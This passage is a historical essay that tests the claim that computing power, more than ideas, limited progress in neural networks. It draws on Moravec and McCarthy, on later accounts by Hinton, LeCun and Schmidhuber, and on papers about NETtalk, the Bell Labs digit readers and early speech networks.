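# Neural Networks of the 1980s and 1990s as a Test of the Compute-Bottleneck Thesis

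## The thesis, and the networks it is tested on

The compute-bottleneck thesis is the claim that a lack of computing power, more than a lack of ideas, limited progress in artificial intelligence (AI). One way to test it is to look at the history of neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal settings. Neural networks drew wide interest in the late 1980s, lost most of their following in the late 1990s, and became the dominant approach to AI after 2012. The successful networks of 2012 used much the same methods as those of 1986 to 1998 but were far larger. This revival is a very good example of the thesis if faster computers made the difference, but the thesis would have to be weakened, perhaps a lot, if the revival had to wait for larger collections of data or new techniques.

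### Moravec and McCarthy

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, stated the thesis in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), writing that AI machines tend to improve "at the same pace that AI researchers get access to faster hardware". As evidence, he described what programs could do at different computing speeds, measured in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). With 1 MIPS a program could track a white line in live video, with 10 MIPS it could follow complex grey patches, and with 100 MIPS it could follow a road. He assumed that AI programs had run on about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, which would make their limited results weak evidence against the ideas behind them.

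Moravec had held this view since his time at Stanford University in the 1970s. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he judged the machines of the day a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks such as seeing. He compared the role of computing speed to that of engine power in flight. Flying is very hard with a weak engine, but with enough power almost anything flies, and engineers can then work out the finer points of lift by experimenting with bad aeroplanes. Faster computers would likewise let AI researchers try schemes that were then impractical, and the results would suggest better ones. Moravec therefore thought that ideas mattered, but that they would mostly come after the computing power.

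Moravec's adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, disagreed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled McCarthy's view that existing computers sufficed for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In his own notes on a draft by Moravec, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, but he thought existing computers could reach it if people programmed them well enough. Three decades later, in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still held that the machines of the 1970s were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them".

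The two men were partly answering different questions. McCarthy asked what a perfect program could do on a given machine, while Moravec asked what sets the pace for researchers who don't have that program. In the 1976 notes, McCarthy granted that the shortest path to AI might include the million-fold increase that Moravec wanted. But he also believed that whenever a computer needed a great deal of calculation to do a task as well as a person, its programmers did not understand the task. Success through brute force therefore could not count against his view, so the history of neural networks bears much more on Moravec's question than on McCarthy's.

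In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) raised a different objection, to Moravec's choice of examples. He observed that they came from chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought processor speed was the limit there. Those researchers had picked problems that seemed to be limited by the amount of knowledge in a program. Progress that tracks hardware in chess and speech is no evidence that progress elsewhere does too. Moravec replied that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under current circumstances, and granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers received enormous power overnight. He also said that human intuition rests on terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as on speed. Hanson asked whether the gathering of that knowledge would keep pace with hardware too,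 and Moravec did not answer directly.

Neural networks became known for their work on images, speech and handwriting, which fall on the side of Hanson's division where the thesis should do best. Moravec wrote in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) that the idea of sufficient hardware could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing". Support for the thesis from these networks would therefore not show that it holds for reasoning. Moravec can't be accused of choosing the example to suit himself, though, since he said in the exchange with his commentators that more specialized designs seemed much superior to neural nets for robots.

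### How a network learns

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the outputs of units in the layer below, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed curve to produce its own output. The bottom layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The top layer gives the answer, such as a score for each of the ten digits. The layers in between are called hidden layers. In a multilayer perceptron, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next.

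Training changes the weights, usually by gradient descent. In a review for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compared this method to going downhill in a landscape where height is error. For each weight, the gradient is the rate at which the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats this, typically with a few examples at a time.

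The gradient is hard to find for weights deep inside the network. One could nudge each weight in turn and rerun the network, but with 60,000 weights this would take 60,000 runs for a single step. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to get all the gradients from one forward pass and one backward pass. Ideas and compute are therefore not always rivals, since an idea like this one can greatly reduce the amount of computing needed.

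*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) sets out a procedure that can be shown on a very small network. The network has one input, one hidden unit and one output unit, and so two weights. Each unit turns its total input x into an output y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. In this example, the input is 1, the first weight is 0.5, the second weight is 2, and the correct answer is 0. In the forward pass, the hidden unit receives 0.5 and outputs 0.622. The output unit receives 2 × 0.622 ≈ 1.245 and outputs 0.776. The error is half the squared difference from the correct answer, or 0.301. The backward pass then runs as follows.

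1. The error rises with the output at a rate equal to the difference between output and correct answer, 0.776.
2. The slope of the curve at the output unit is y(1 − y) = 0.174. The error therefore rises with that unit's total input at a rate of 0.776 × 0.174 = 0.135.
3. The second weight multiplies the hidden unit's output, so its gradient is 0.135 × 0.622 = 0.084.
4. To go one layer further back, multiply 0.135 by the second weight, 2, then by the slope at the hidden unit, 0.235, and then by the input, 1. The first weight's gradient is 0.063.

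Subtracting each gradient from its weight gives 0.437 and 1.916. With these weights, the output falls to 0.762 and the error to 0.290. Training repeats this step many times. Each layer on the way back multiplies the error signal by another slope, which for this curve is never more than a quarter. This is one cause of the vanishing gradient, the shrinking of the error signal in deep networks.

In a convolutional layer, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, and all the units in a group apply the same weights to their different patches, because a feature worth detecting in one place is probably worth detecting in another. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network of this kind built at AT&T Bell Laboratories. In one group of 576 units, each unit covered a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and all 576 shared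 the same 26 weights (25 for the pixels and one constant term). With separate weights for each unit, the group would have needed 14,976. The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 separate weights to learn.

This economy guards against overfitting, in which a network fits the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones. Researchers detect overfitting with a test set, which is a set of examples kept out of training. The Bell Labs network made errors on 1.1% of its training digits and 3.4% of its test digits. According to Le Cun and colleagues, a fully connected network powerful enough for the task would have had far too many weights to generalize correctly. A bigger computer could have run that network, but researchers would still have needed more digits to train it well.

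A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a network, while a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Bell Labs ran its trained network on a chip that could do at most 12.5 million multiply-and-add steps a second, or 25 million FLOP per second. Reading one digit takes roughly one such step per connection, about 98,000 in all, so at full speed the chip could have read about 127 digits a second. It actually read a little over 30, and such gaps between peak and actual speed are common.

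### From 1986 to 2012

Several groups discovered backpropagation independently in the 1970s and 1980s. The 1986 paper by Rumelhart and colleagues made it popular. Its demonstrations were on tiny problems, such as training a network to tell which of 64 patterns were symmetric. Three years later the Bell Labs team had a network reading handwritten postcodes from real US mail. When the team set aside the most doubtful 9% of the digits, the error rate on the rest fell to 1%.

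By the late 1990s a system descended from that work was reading more than 10% of the cheques in the United States. But according to a 2015 review by LeCun and colleagues, most machine-learning researchers had by then given up on neural networks, and specialists in vision and speech ignored them. Interest returned around 2006, when researchers found they could prepare a deep network by first training its layers on unlabelled data. From 2009 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games, sped up the training of speech networks by a factor of 10 or 20.

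The field as a whole changed its mind about neural networks after 2012, when AlexNet, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's five guesses included the right answer for 85% of the images, 10 percentage points better than the previous year's winner. However, *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, a rejoinder to the 2015 review, cites an earlier success by convolutional networks on GPUs, which won a traffic-sign contest in 2011 with half the error rate of humans.

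### Three forms of the thesis

"Compute was the bottleneck" can mean at least three things, and evidence that sinks one of them may leave another untouched.

The strong form of the thesis is that the methods of about 1990 would have succeeded unchanged on modern hardware, given a larger network. This form is the easiest to refute, since one careful rerun that fails on a task where modern networks succeed would be strong evidence against it. A successful rerun is harder to interpret. If the old code works only when it also gets a modern collection of images, the old methods were good enough, but they may have lacked data rather than compute.

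The moderate form of the thesis accepts that the old methods had faults, but holds that compute was still the main limit and that the missing fixes were either small or bound to turn up soon once researchers had fast machines. If so, later fixes should mostly save time, so that an old network with several times more compute catches up with a new one, and the fixes should appear soon after the compute does. The first prediction is a much better test, because fixes that appear after fast machines arrive fit the moderate form but might also have appeared for other reasons. If old networks fall further behind new ones as scale increases, that would count against the moderate form regardless of when the fixes appeared.

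In a toy model that Moravec sketched for Hanson, full AI requires discoveries as well as computing power, and the discoveries take work. A thousand researchers reach full AI in year 20, when an ordinary workstation becomes powerful enough. Ten researchers with supercomputers would have the necessary power by year 14, but Moravec doubted that so few people could get through enough trial and error by then. Hanson noted that if the number of researchers made no difference to how efficiently they worked, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Anyone who says that the fixes "would have come anyway" needs to explain who would have found them, and how quickly.

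In the weak form of the thesis, compute was necessary, but the field needed data or new algorithms just as much. If so, an enlarged old network should improve for a while and then stall, even with more compute, until someone changes the data or the method. The weak form leaves out most of Moravec's claim, because it drops the "more than" from the thesis. It still conflicts with McCarthy's view that the computers of the 1970s were enough.

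### A test, with everything moving at once

A good test of the thesis would keep the methods fixed while computing power rises, but the history of AI rarely provides one. One of Moravec's own examples is the reading of printed text. In the late 1980s, programs ran on machines of about 10 MIPS and relied on hand-built feature detectors. Later programs, running at over 100 MIPS, could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Speed and method changed together, so the improvement cannot be credited to speed alone.

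Neural networks come closer to the ideal. The equations of 1986 and the layout of the 1989 digit reader are both in print, and backpropagation and convolution were still central to AlexNet. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* compares AlexNet with a document-reading network that Yann LeCun, who had led the Bell Labs work, described in 1998. The two differ little in design, but the older network had 60,000 adjustable weights and AlexNet had 60 million. Computers had also changed greatly in between. AlexNet's two GPUs trained it hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor of its day could have.

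Training data and methods changed along with compute, which complicates the test. The Bell Labs team trained on 9,840 digits in 1989, while the ImageNet contest supplied about 1.4 million photographs. LeCun and colleagues credited the 2012 result to GPUs, a different activation function, dropout (a technique that reduces overfitting), and extra training examples made by deforming existing ones. They did not say how much each contributed. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who created ImageNet, described 2012 as the moment when "three fundamental elements of modern AI converged for the first time", meaning neural networks, large datasets and GPUs. Understanding AI argues that even with a big enough supercomputer in the early 1990s, LeCun would have lacked the images to train a network of AlexNet's size.

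The three causes are also not independent. Li and a student calculated that labelling ImageNet with hired undergraduates would take more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut this to two. The thesis is much more informative if compute means training compute, the arithmetic that goes into the network itself. Data is then a separate cause, although someone who counts the internet as part of "better computers" could claim ImageNet for the thesis. New methods are harder to separate from compute because, as Moravec pointed out about aeroplanes, researchers find them partly by running experiments, and faster machines allow more experiments.

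Researchers can run the 1989 Bell Labs design on a modern computer with its original data, or remove later fixes from a modern network one at a time. These tests are indirect, because nobody can observe what Bell Labs would have achieved in 1989 with a modern GPU but without ImageNet or dropout.

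## What Hinton, LeCun and others said afterwards

Several of the people who built these networks have explained why the first wave disappointed, and most of them mention slow computers. The fullest record comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who co-authored the 1986 backpropagation paper and later supervised the students behind AlexNet. He gave at least seven accounts between 2012 and 2026. They overlap a good deal, but the causes he lists change from one to the next.

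### Hinton's list

In a 2012 lecture, Hinton argued against the popular explanation that backpropagation couldn't make use of many layers. He said computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets (collections in which every example comes with its right answer) hundreds of times too small. He also said researchers had given their deep networks starting weights that were too small, so the error signal died out on its way back through the layers. But he mentioned only computers and data in his summaries at the beginning and end of the lecture.

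The omitted fault, poor starting weights, counts against the thesis because fixing it takes no extra computing power. In the two-weight network of the previous section, the first weight had a gradient of 0.063. If the second weight starts at 0.1 instead of 2, that gradient drops to 0.003. A faster computer could partly make up for this by taking many more steps, but larger starting weights avoid the problem. If Hinton is right, the strong form of the thesis fails for deep networks, at least as researchers usually set them up. This doesn't refute the moderate form, since choosing better starting weights is a very small fix.

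Hinton named the same three causes in an interview for *Deep Learning Comes of Age* (Communications of the ACM, 2013). In a 2017 prologue to the AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton left out the starting weights. They wrote that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation", and that many researchers had wrongly thought it too difficult to train a deep network from random weights.

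In the body of the same paper, written in 2012, the team gave methods much more credit. They had replaced saturating units, whose output levels off for large inputs, with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. They wrote that they could not have experimented with networks of that size using saturating units. They also reported substantial overfitting without dropout. So the short list in the prologue doesn't mean the old methods would have been enough.

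Hinton came closest to crediting compute alone in his 2018 Turing Award lecture, which circulates as *Hinton, Turing Award 2018 Final Nail in The Coffin*. He called increased computing power "the deciding factor". But in the same passage he attributed backpropagation's success mainly to labelled data and computing power together, and he credited both Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, and the engineers who made computers fast. He also listed three technical advances from 2005 to 2009: unsupervised pre-training, dropout and ReLUs. He described these as the bread and butter of researchers like himself, interesting to them but secondary to the main story.

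Hinton told the story differently in a *Wired* interview of May 2019, which New Savanna's *Geoffrey Hinton neural network pioneer* (2019) quotes. He recalled that, apart from fairly simple tasks such as reading handwriting, "we didn't know how to train" most deep networks in the 1980s. Then, in about 2005, he came up with a way of training them without labels. This account, in which the obstacle was a missing idea, is hard to reconcile with the 2017 prologue, which treats the difficulty of training from random weights as a mistaken belief. Both can be true if the difficulty was real on small machines with badly chosen weights and disappeared on large ones with well-chosen weights. But in that case, we can't tell from Hinton's testimony whether the larger machines or the better-chosen weights made the difference.

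Hinton's Nobel lecture of December 2024, *Transcript of Nobel Prize Lecture* (Hinton, 2024), gives an example of an idea removing a compute limit. The lecture was about the Boltzmann machine, a network of noisy on-off units that Hinton and Terry Sejnowski devised in 1983. The machine learns by comparing how its units behave when the visible ones are given real data with how they behave when the network runs freely and produces its own data. The program strengthens the connection between two units that are often on together in the first case, and weakens it if they are often on together in the second. Before each comparison the network has to settle into a statistical balance, which takes very long in a big network with large weights, and Hinton said the machines were "just much too slow".

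A simpler design and a training shortcut rescued Boltzmann machines, not faster hardware. Seventeen years later, Hinton realized that if he removed the connections between hidden units, these units would reach their balance in a single step when the data was present. For the other half of the procedure, he used a shortcut in which the network computes its hidden units from the data, reconstructs the data from them, computes the hidden units once more, and stops. Researchers then stacked these restricted Boltzmann machines to give deep networks good starting weights. Hinton called the machines "historical enzymes" because they helped researchers see that deep networks could work, then dropped out of use once people had found other ways to set the starting weights. So when a researcher of the 1980s says that a method was too slow, waiting for a better computer wasn't necessarily the only cure.

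Hinton gave his most recent account to Tom Mitchell in early 2026 on *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the history of the field. He said that the 1986 method had needed more data and more compute, and that he and his colleagues had not realized this was the main problem. He also mentioned "other little problems", namely the choice of neurons and how to prevent overfitting, and added that someone had to invent transformers, the network design behind current language models, to make the method really efficient. His view is almost the moderate form of the thesis, except that he gives data as much weight as compute.

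### LeCun, Platt and Schmidhuber

Yann LeCun also told Communications of the ACM in 2013 that multilayer networks with pre-training work very well given "very fast machines and very large datasets", both of which had arrived only recently. The article also credits LeCun's "simple architectural tricks". His convolutional networks were an exception to the general disappointment, and the article attributes their success to working on small patches of the input, which reduced the number of connections and therefore the arithmetic. In the late 1980s, LeCun had in effect found a way around the shortage of compute for one kind of problem.

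John Platt, who managed machine-learning groups at Microsoft Research, put more weight on method in the same article. Before pre-training, he said, "if you initialized purely randomly, the systems would get lost". By the time the article appeared, AlexNet had won the ImageNet contest after starting from random weights, without pre-training. Its builders did choose the starting values with some care, drawing the weights from a narrow bell curve and setting some of the constant terms to 1 so that the ReLUs would receive positive inputs early in training. Platt was probably right about the networks he had known, but AlexNet shows that pre-training was not the only solution.

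Jürgen Schmidhuber has long disputed Hinton and LeCun's version of the history, which makes his agreement with them about hardware useful evidence. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), he titles one section "It's the Hardware, Stupid!" and estimates that computing has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941. At that rate it became about 25,000 times cheaper between 1990 and 2012, which fits Hinton's "thousands of times too slow". The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because Hinton cited no experiment as the source of his figure, and it may simply be a rough measure of how much computers had improved by the time he was speaking.

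Schmidhuber also dates most of the later fixes to before 1992. He puts ReLUs in 1969, a forerunner of dropout around 1990 and unsupervised pre-training in 1991. If he is right, several of the missing methods were already in print, but researchers didn't know they mattered. That fits Moravec's comparison with bad aeroplanes. But Schmidhuber doesn't attribute everything to hardware. He calls vanishing and exploding gradients the fundamental problem of deep learning, and he traces the designs that address it to work his group began in 1991. His group's 2010 experiment with old methods on a GPU is better evidence about the role of hardware than anything in his history.

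The table sets out what each person named.

| Account | Computing power | Labelled data | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2012 lecture | Thousands of times too slow | Hundreds of times too small | Starting weights too small |
| Hinton in Communications of the ACM, 2013 | Too slow | Too little | No good way to set starting weights |
| LeCun in Communications of the ACM, 2013 | Fast machines only just available | Large datasets only just available | Pre-training |
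| Platt in Communications of the ACM, 2013 | Much more than before | Much more than before | Random starting weights "get lost" |
| Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2017 | "Hugely more" needed | "Far more" needed | None in the prologue; ReLUs and dropout in the paper |
| Hinton, Turing Award lecture | "The deciding factor" | Part of the main reason | Pre-training, dropout, ReLUs |
| Schmidhuber, 2022 | Ten times cheaper every five years | No section on it | Vanishing and exploding gradients |
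| Hinton to Mitchell, 2026 | Main problem, with data | Main problem, with compute | Neurons, regularization, transformers |

Nobody in the table gives compute as the only cause. Everyone except Schmidhuber also cites data, and everyone cites at least one fault or improvement in the methods, if we count the whole AlexNet paper and not just its prologue. The accounts therefore give little support to the strong form of the thesis. They are compatible with both the moderate and the weak form, because someone who lists three causes seldom says what would have happened with only two of them in place.

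### People, software and missing ideas

Some of the delay came from the decisions of reviewers and researchers rather than from machines, data or mathematics. Hinton recalled in his Turing Award lecture that the leading computer-vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his co-workers even though it beat the best existing results. One reviewer objected that the paper taught nothing about vision because the network had learned everything. LeCun later saw that a neural network could win the ImageNet contest, but Hinton told Mitchell that the students and postdocs in LeCun's laboratory all declined to try. In Toronto, Ilya Sutskever had the same idea and wanted Alex Krizhevsky to do the work, though Hinton was not keen at first. Krizhevsky then wrote convolution code for multiple GPUs, which Hinton believes was much better than anyone else's.

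By that point the images and the chips were both available, so the profession's scepticism and a shortage of willing programmers can explain only a few years of delay at the end. They may have caused more delay in the 1990s, when few people were left to look for the fixes.

McCarthy thought a lack of ideas was the obstacle, but he was speaking of AI in general. Among people who work on machine learning, Mitchell (2026) says something similar in the lecture that opens his podcast, *Machine Learning*. People tried for fifty years to write intelligent programs by hand, he says, and discovered about a decade ago that it was easier to train them. He doesn't mention hardware in this explanation. But training was already an old idea by then. In the same lecture, Mitchell describes a draughts program from the 1950s that learned to beat the man who wrote it by playing against itself for eight to ten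 hours. Mitchell's explanation doesn't account for why people took so long to discover that training works better. When he interviewed Hinton, he called the years after 1986 a "long period of waiting for more data and more compute".

Hinton has never claimed that scale is enough for everything. In a November 2020 interview (*AI pioneer Geoff Hinton*, 2020), he said that further progress would take "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs" as well as a massive increase in scale.

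### What the same people believed earlier

Hinton inferred his diagnosis later rather than remembering it from the time. He said in his 2012 lecture that he, Rumelhart and Williams had worked out backpropagation in 1981, found that it did poorly on the first problem they tried, and dropped it. He went back to it in 1985 and found that it worked pretty well. One discouraging trial had delayed the work by four years, and he did not blame the computer.

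Hinton told Mitchell that he had withdrawn as an author of a well-known set of books on neural networks shortly before publication, because backpropagation was to be their main subject and he thought it "a silly idea" compared with Boltzmann machines. After the 1986 paper, he and his colleagues came to believe they could solve everything with backpropagation and plenty of training data.

When this hope failed, people blamed the theory or the learning method. Hinton's 2012 lecture included a written bet from 1995 in which neither side wagered on faster computers. Larry Jackel of Bell Labs bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why big networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of the rival support vector machine, bet that they would not, and that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

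Hinton worked on learning without labels for much of the following period, and in 2013 he still recommended it to Communications of the ACM as "much more like what people do". LeCun told the magazine that there was a wave of excitement about applying unsupervised learning to deep networks, and another about ordinary supervised training. AlexNet had learned entirely from labelled images. Hinton had set supervised learning aside for years as the wrong way to learn, but it won over the field once there were enough labels and enough computation.

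But he did act on the importance of hardware before 2012. By his account to Mitchell, he told about a thousand researchers at a talk in 2009 to buy Nvidia GPUs, which would make their programs run about thirty times as fast. This advice is better evidence than a diagnosis from 2017, because he had something to lose if he was wrong.

### How far to trust the witnesses

Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet for five to six days on two GPUs. They wrote in 2012 that its size was limited mainly by the GPUs' memory and by how long they were willing to train it, and they predicted that results would improve if they simply waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets. These are first-hand statements made at the time, so hindsight did not shape them. The best error rate in the ImageNet contest did fall, from about 16% to about 5% by 2015, but other groups had also redesigned the networks by then,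 so faster GPUs and bigger datasets were not the only cause.

Nobody knows first-hand what a 1990 network would have done on a 2012 machine, and researchers have been confidently wrong about such questions before. In Galanos and Hinton (2024), an interview about the history of AI at Edinburgh, Hinton recalled the belief that networks got trapped in local optima, which are settings where every small change makes the error worse although much better settings exist elsewhere. He said people believed this for many years without checking whether a stuck network really was at such a point. He added that every new way of displaying what happened inside a network had shown him that he was wrong about it. His own list of causes should be treated with the same caution until someone tests it.

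Recollections of other people's opinions are even less reliable. Hinton told Galanos that John McCarthy and James Lighthill, the mathematician who wrote a damaging report on British AI in the 1970s, had both assumed that computers would never become a million times faster. But McCarthy conceded in his 1976 notes that the shortest path to AI might involve such an increase. Retellings also tend to make the bad years sound worse than they were. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026) quotes a newspaper profile of LeCun that describes neural networks in his student days as "practically a dead field". One reader replied that the field can't have been so dead if Bell Labs was willing to hire him to work on it.

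Hinton backed neural networks all along, so the explanation that computers were too slow suits him, because it means he was right but early. Schmidhuber has a similar stake, because the older the decisive ideas are, the more credit goes to people who published early, and he concedes that his history may seem to involve a conflict of interest. The two rivals' agreement about hardware is therefore some evidence, but weaker than agreement between people with opposite stakes would be. Hinton is more believable when he speaks against his own interest, such as by giving much of the credit to chip designers and dataset builders, or by admitting that he and his colleagues chose their starting weights badly.

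Survivorship bias is probably the most serious problem with these recollections. Interviewers seek out the people whose methods succeeded, and many researchers whose methods failed might also say that they needed a bigger computer. Hinton backed a method of each kind, backpropagation and the Boltzmann machine. In the 1980s he and Sejnowski were "completely convinced" that the Boltzmann machine was how the brain works, and he thought it a much better idea than backpropagation. Computers have since become vastly faster, and backpropagation is used everywhere, but the original Boltzmann machine has not come back.

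## What the networks achieved at the time, and why most researchers left them

Papers from the 1980s and 1990s offer a check on these recollections. In them, researchers recorded how large their networks were, how long training took, and what happened when they tried a bigger one. Some also described what limited their work.

### NETtalk

The best-known early demonstration was NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, gave the network seven letters of text at a time and trained it to produce the sound of the middle letter, using the three letters on either side as context. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units for features of speech such as voicing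 and stress. A commercial speech synthesizer turned the output into sound. The network had 18,629 weights.

After 50 passes through a transcript of 1,024 words spoken by a young child, NETtalk got 95% of the sounds right. On the next 439 words from the same child, which it had not been trained on, it got 78%. This was impressive for a program that started with no knowledge of English, but well short of the accuracy a product would need. If errors are independent, a program that gets 78% of sounds right pronounces a five-sound word correctly less than a third of the time.

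Sejnowski and Rosenberg wrote that their computing resources limited them to small networks. Their VAX computer processed about two letters a second when training a network of 10,000 weights, and training a network with a seven-letter window took a few days. Every way they tried of enlarging the network helped at least a little. On the 1,000 most common English words, accuracy levelled off at 82% with no hidden units and reached 98% with 120. Widening the window from seven letters to eleven raised accuracy from 95% to 97.5%.

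Training data was easy to get, because any dictionary that gives pronunciations can supply examples. A network trained on the 1,000 most common words got 77% of the sounds right across a dictionary of 20,012 words, and after five training passes through the whole dictionary it got 90%. In a later, unpublished run with an eleven-letter window and 18,000 training words, Sejnowski got 92% on 2,000 words that were new to the network. NETtalk fits the thesis well because the method worked, the data existed, and computer time was the main shortage. But longer training could not have fixed every error. The right way to pronounce "read", for instance, depends on grammar, and a seven-letter window is often too narrow to include the words that determine it.

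### Digit readers at Bell Labs

Two years later, *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described a convolutional network that read the digits in US zip codes. The details here come from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt the network in 2022. It had about 1,000 units and 9,760 weights, and was trained on 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took 23 passes through these images and three days on a Sun workstation. The finished network misread 5.0% of the test digits but only ten (0.14%) of the training digits.

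The low training error is a problem for the compute-bottleneck thesis. The network misclassified only ten of its 7,291 training digits, so it already had enough weights to fit nearly all of them, and adding more could barely have reduced that error. It did worse on new digits, and the usual remedies for that are more training examples or a design better suited to the task.

The Bell Labs team chose a better design. Its next network had 2,578 weights, in the layout described in the first section. Le Cun and colleagues made it by pruning a network with four times as many free weights, using a technique they called Optimal Brain Damage, which removes the weights that matter least to the error. All of the smaller network's test errors were on handwritten digits, where its error rate was about 4.6%, slightly better than its predecessor's 5.0%. Its training set also included 2,549 printed digits,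 so the comparison isn't exact. The smaller network did more arithmetic per digit because each weight served more connections. Computing power was therefore useful to the team, but the team couldn't use it to learn more weights without more data.

Le Cun and colleagues traced about half of the digit network's remaining errors to faulty segmentation, where earlier software had cut the digits out of the postcode badly, and another quarter to wrong labels, so a larger network could not have removed most of them. They also wrote that backpropagation scaled far better on this real task than its results on small artificial problems had suggested.

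By 1998 the team had a much larger network, LeNet-5, with 60,000 weights. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) trained it on MNIST, a benchmark of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images that they had assembled from the handwriting of census employees and high-school students. LeNet-5 takes a 32-by-32-pixel image. Its first layer detects six kinds of local feature at every position. The next layer averages blocks of four neighbouring outputs. This halves the resolution but keeps each feature's rough position, which is enough to recognize a digit. A second pair of layers does the same with 16 kinds of more complex feature, and the last layers combine the results into a score for each digit.

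LeNet-5 misread 0.95% of the test digits. When the team added 540,000 randomly distorted copies of the training images, the error rate fell to 0.8%. Training took two to three days on a single 200 MHz processor, about as long as the 1989 network had taken on a Sun workstation.

The team also tested two smaller relatives of LeNet-5 on the same digits. LeNet-1, which dates from about 1989 and has 2,600 weights, misread 1.7% of them, and LeNet-4, with 17,000 weights, misread 1.1%. Most of the improvement in this series came from making a convolutional network larger, without changing the learning principle. LeCun and colleagues wrote that in 1989 a network as complex as LeNet-5 would have needed several weeks of training and more data than was available, and was "therefore not even considered".

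This is probably the most direct statement on the thesis from the 1990s, and it names two limits. The data limit looks like the harder of the two. Several weeks of training was a heavy demand, but a determined laboratory could have managed it once, whereas more computing time would not have produced the missing digits. The same paper begins by crediting a decade of progress to cheap machines with fast arithmetic, large databases, and learning methods able to exploit them. Hinton and LeCun later used much the same list to explain the success of deep learning.

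LeNet-5 was the core of a cheque-reading system that the NCR Corporation sold to banks. Software reading a cheque has to separate the digits before it can recognise them. The standard approach was to make many possible cuts, have the network score every candidate piece, and pick the sequence of cuts with the best total score. Training a network for this ordinarily required someone to label many badly cut pieces by hand, and the correct label for a piece such as the right half of a 4 isn't obvious. LeCun and colleagues avoided this by training the whole system at once on complete strings of characters. They reported that it read several million cheques a day in their abstract, and millions a month in their introduction. On either figure, neural networks were doing useful commercial work while most researchers were losing interest in them.

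### What happened when researchers scaled up

Bell Labs soon had more digits than its computers could process quickly. By 1993, testing one change to LeNet's design on 60,000 digits could take three weeks. Researchers saved time by comparing designs on a small part of the data, but the best design on a small training set is often not the best on a large one. That year, Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs proposed predicting the result of a long run from several short ones, using the regular way errors change as the training set grows.

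LeCun and colleagues give a formula for the gap between a network's error on test examples and its error on training examples. The gap is roughly k(h/P)^α, where P is the number of training examples, h measures the capacity of the network, k is a constant, and α lies between 0.5 and 1. Halving the gap takes four times as many examples if α is 0.5, and twice as many if α is 1. Bigger networks need more data because raising h widens the gap unless P rises too. The team used capacity estimates based on such measurements to conclude that LeNet-1 was too small, and the estimates helped guide the search that led to LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, partly making up for the lack of a faster computer.

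In speech recognition, early experiments with larger networks were discouraging. In *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets* (1989), Morgan and Bourlard reported on networks that identified speech sounds in recordings of one German speaker. They had 100 sentences for training, which they divided into 26,767 short slices. A network with 20 hidden units identified 62.7% of the slices in a separate set of test sentences. A network with 200 hidden units did much better on the training sentences but identified only 59.6% of the test slices. They kept the drop small, despite a tenfold increase in weights, by adjusting the training when the test results got worse. They had enough computing power to run the larger network, but it did not improve their test results.

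Ten years later Nelson Morgan had far more recordings. He and Daniel Ellis, both at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, were working on the automatic transcription of American broadcast news. In *Size matters* (1999), they measured how the error depends on network size, the amount of training data and training time. This is the best test of the thesis from that period, because they kept the type of network fixed while changing its scale.

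Their network was very simple. It took nine consecutive frames of sound, passed them through one large hidden layer, and gave a probability for each of 54 phonetic categories. A separate program then searched for the most likely sequence of words, using these probabilities, a pronouncing dictionary and statistics on which words tend to follow one another. Researchers usually score speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

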